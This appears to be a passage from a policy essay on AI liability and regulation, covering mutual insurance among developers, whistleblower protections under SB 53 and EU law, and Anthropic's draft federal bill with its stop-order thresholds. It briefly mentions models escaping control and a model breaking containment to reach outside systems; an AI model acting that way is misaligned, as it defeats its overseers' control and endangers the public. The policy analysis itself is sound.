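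The first company's own incentive has not changed, however, because it still can't lose more than €100 billion. All the additional pressure has to come from its rivals, who need a way to monitor and influence it. Friedman expects them to find one, perhaps by forming a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done despite competing for clients. They might also share their safety research, since each would then have a stake in the others' safety.

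The four rivals may well disagree about who should pay. Each gains €100 million from the precaution even if it contributes nothing, so each would like the other three to pay for it. The same free-riding problem made the slowdown hard to arrange. A mutual insurer with compulsory membership and fixed premiums would reduce free riding, but a regulator would have to set the terms, which removes some of the appeal of letting the companies work things out themselves. Companies in countries that don't require membership would be exempt.

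Closer contact between rivals may encourage them to collude against customers and newcomers, as a joint slowdown might. Rivals would also have a reason to keep quiet, because a company that published evidence tying another's model to a disaster would have to pay more itself. Regulators therefore could not rely on the companies to report on each other after a disaster.

Friedman would charge each company in proportion to how risky it is, and suggests estimating this from measures such as its computing power and its revenue from AI products. These mainly measure size, so careful companies have the most obvious complaint. A large company that tests everything could owe more than a small one that tests nothing, and would have little reason to become even more careful. A better formula would include audit results, if auditors could be trusted not to flatter the companies that pay them.

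Even with a better formula, a company might have to pay for a disaster it had no part in. A defender can answer that having to pay doesn't mean being blamed. All these companies profit from an industry that endangers the public, and somebody has to bear losses that the guilty party can't cover. On this view, the careful company is like Rothberg's implicated subject, connected with the harm and benefiting from that connection, but not guilty of it. Most people accept something similar in nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident at an American reactor costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, every reactor operator in the country owes a contribution up to a fixed maximum. The maximum protects careful operators from ruin, but Kierans and colleagues point out that a cap on liability doesn't limit the harm itself. Victims or taxpayers bear the loss above the cap.

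### Protecting employees who report

All these remedies depend on information that often only employees have. SB 53 therefore forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send anyone who files a report monthly updates on what they have done about it.

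These rules support only some of the individual duties discussed earlier. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, including the evaluator in the hospital case, but it might not cover her concern, since an attack on one hospital may not amount to a catastrophe. Her safest course would be to report that the company had broken its published framework, if the framework promised the tests. A capability researcher who notices odd behaviour in a model falls outside these provisions, although Politi would say she has a duty to speak up. California's general whistleblower law may protect her, but only if she reasonably believes that something illegal has happened. Contractors have less protection than either of these employees.

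Jacob Coxon would have had little to report under SB 53, because his complaint was about the race as a whole. Whistleblower law is designed for reports of particular dangers and breaches, and it does not protect an employee who tells journalists that the whole enterprise is a mistake.

European law protects whistleblowers more broadly. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and it protects contractors as well as employees. It also protects people who go public if the authorities have failed to act on a report or there is an imminent danger to the public.

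Three dismissals at OpenAI in 2026 show how hard it can be to tell whether an employer has retaliated. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, says that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in simultaneous meetings and, by their account, gave each a different, weak reason. OpenAI later cited a larger breach of trust but didn't say what it was. Wiblin cites a *Wall Street Journal* report linking the dismissals to a leak investigation, but that link doesn't establish that any of the three leaked anything. A court could order the company to produce its evidence, but that takes a long time. Meanwhile, the safety team has lost three people, and its remaining members have seen that they could be fired too.

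### The federal bill that Anthropic drafted

The United States has no federal law on frontier AI safety. In October 2026 *Politico* obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require the largest developers to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers, report major incidents, and submit to regular review by outside evaluators. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have to tell the Department of Commerce within 72 hours.

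The dispute is mostly about what the government could do next. Commerce could not stop a model itself. It would have to ask a single federal court in Washington, and Wiblin describes what it would have to prove:

1. The risk is imminent, with a specific explanation of how and when the model could cause catastrophic harm.
2. Nothing less restrictive than a stop order would prevent it.
3. The case stands on its own evidence, because the judge would decide afresh without deferring to the department.

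Under Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill, the harm would have to exceed $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, a model escaping control, or automated research that worsens these dangers, as Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026) reports. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that this leaves out other harms, such as fraud. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who campaigns for AI safety laws, added that the court would have to consider how much an order would harm the developer.

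An order would expire after 45 days, and the department would have to prove its whole case again to renew it. If a company needed 180 days to make a model safe, the department would have to win four times. If the hearings were independent and it had an 80 per cent chance at each, it would win all four about 41 per cent of the time. Wiblin also doubts that a credible one-in-ten chance of human extinction next year would count as imminent, since the draft defines the word as "present or impending".

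Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs guarding against abuse, but that "the bar can’t be so high that the power never gets used". He correctly said that the threshold came directly from Californian law, but that law, SB 53, uses the same numbers to determine which risks a company must plan for and report. Requiring companies to plan only for very large disasters is more reasonable than making the government wait until one is imminent before it can stop anything. Cimino also noted that the draft would require companies to report when a model breaks containment and reaches outside systems. This would plainly cover the Hugging Face attack, so on that point the draft is better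 than SB 53.

Anthropic has reason to fear a government with wide discretion. The Trump administration barred it from Pentagon contracts in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. Bullock, who thought the draft "pretty reasonable", observed that emergency powers are among the easiest for a hostile president to misuse. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a competing bill in July, the FRONTIER Act, which would give the commerce secretary those powers and would license evaluators. But fear of the commerce secretary is a poor reason to make the secretary the only official who can seek to stop a model. Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general apply to the same court, so that a model could be stopped even if the secretary was unwilling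 to act.

The leaked draft would bar states from requiring safety plans, outside evaluations or incident reports, and so override most of the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. It also lists the states' power to halt a dangerous model, but doesn't connect this clause to the part that overrides state law. As written, states would keep the power, though Wiblin thinks the drafters probably meant to remove it. If that power were removed, state legislatures could no longer give their courts a way to stop a dangerous model. Ordinary negligence claims would survive, because the draft preserves liability under state common law.

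This is hard to reconcile with what the company had said before. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its June policy framework that states should keep full authority to legislate in the absence of a strong federal law. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposed overriding state law unless the federal law was at least as strong as that framework. Alex Bores, one of the five state legislators, replied that the draft was weaker than the framework and in places weaker than existing state laws, so by Anthropic's own standard it should not override any of them. Cimino promised to revise the wording and to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's capacity to shut down a model, but he did not say that states could order a lab to shut one down.

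President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that aimed to block state AI laws. One possible argument against these laws is that they burden trade between states, but the Institute for Law & AI thinks the best-known frontier safety laws would probably survive that argument in court. A federal statute could override them much more easily.

### Whether obeying the law is enough

Suppose a developer publishes its framework, follows it, files every report on time and releases a model that criminals then use to kill three patients. Its head of safety says the company did everything the law required. Lawyers would ask whether it was still negligent. Morally, perhaps its researchers are entitled to get on with their research if legislators have decided which precautions the company must take.

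The philosopher Thomas Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, examines a similar defence for scientists whose discoveries others might misuse. He explains that we can sometimes achieve moral aims more efficiently by giving different people different responsibilities. A lawyer argues for her client and leaves it to the courts to make the system just. A shopkeeper may cut his prices to drive out a competitor, without weighing the harm to her, because the government regulates the market for the common good. Scientists might likewise pursue knowledge and leave regulators to judge how people will use it. This would avoid duplicating work, give each job to those best qualified for it, and let one agency assess a whole kind of research at once.

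Douglas finds two faults in the argument. First, the division of labour is an ideal, and it justifies a scientist's silence only if regulators are actually judging the uses of her work. Second, even if they are, scientists should make at least a quick assessment when there is a clear and severe risk of misuse, because this would take little time and might prevent something terrible. Douglas concludes that scientists may leave the uses of their work to others in most cases, but not in the cases people worry about.

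SB 53 fails his condition because the company decides what level of risk is acceptable, and the state checks that the company has published its decision and kept to it. A researcher who leaves the judgement to the regulator has therefore left it to her own employer, which may be assuming that the regulator would have objected if anything were wrong. The EU comes closer to meeting it, because the Commission can examine a model and order its withdrawal. If the Commission does this competently, researchers will be entitled to rely on it for ordinary risks. But an engineer who sees that a model can plan an attack the Commission has never tested for still has to say so.

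A company has less excuse than its researchers, because it can influence the rules. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones. Lobbying can be part of a company's moral duty if it leads to a regulator that actually judges the risks. But if a company has asked Congress for a threshold of 50 deaths, it can hardly answer the families of three dead patients by saying that the law required nothing more of it.
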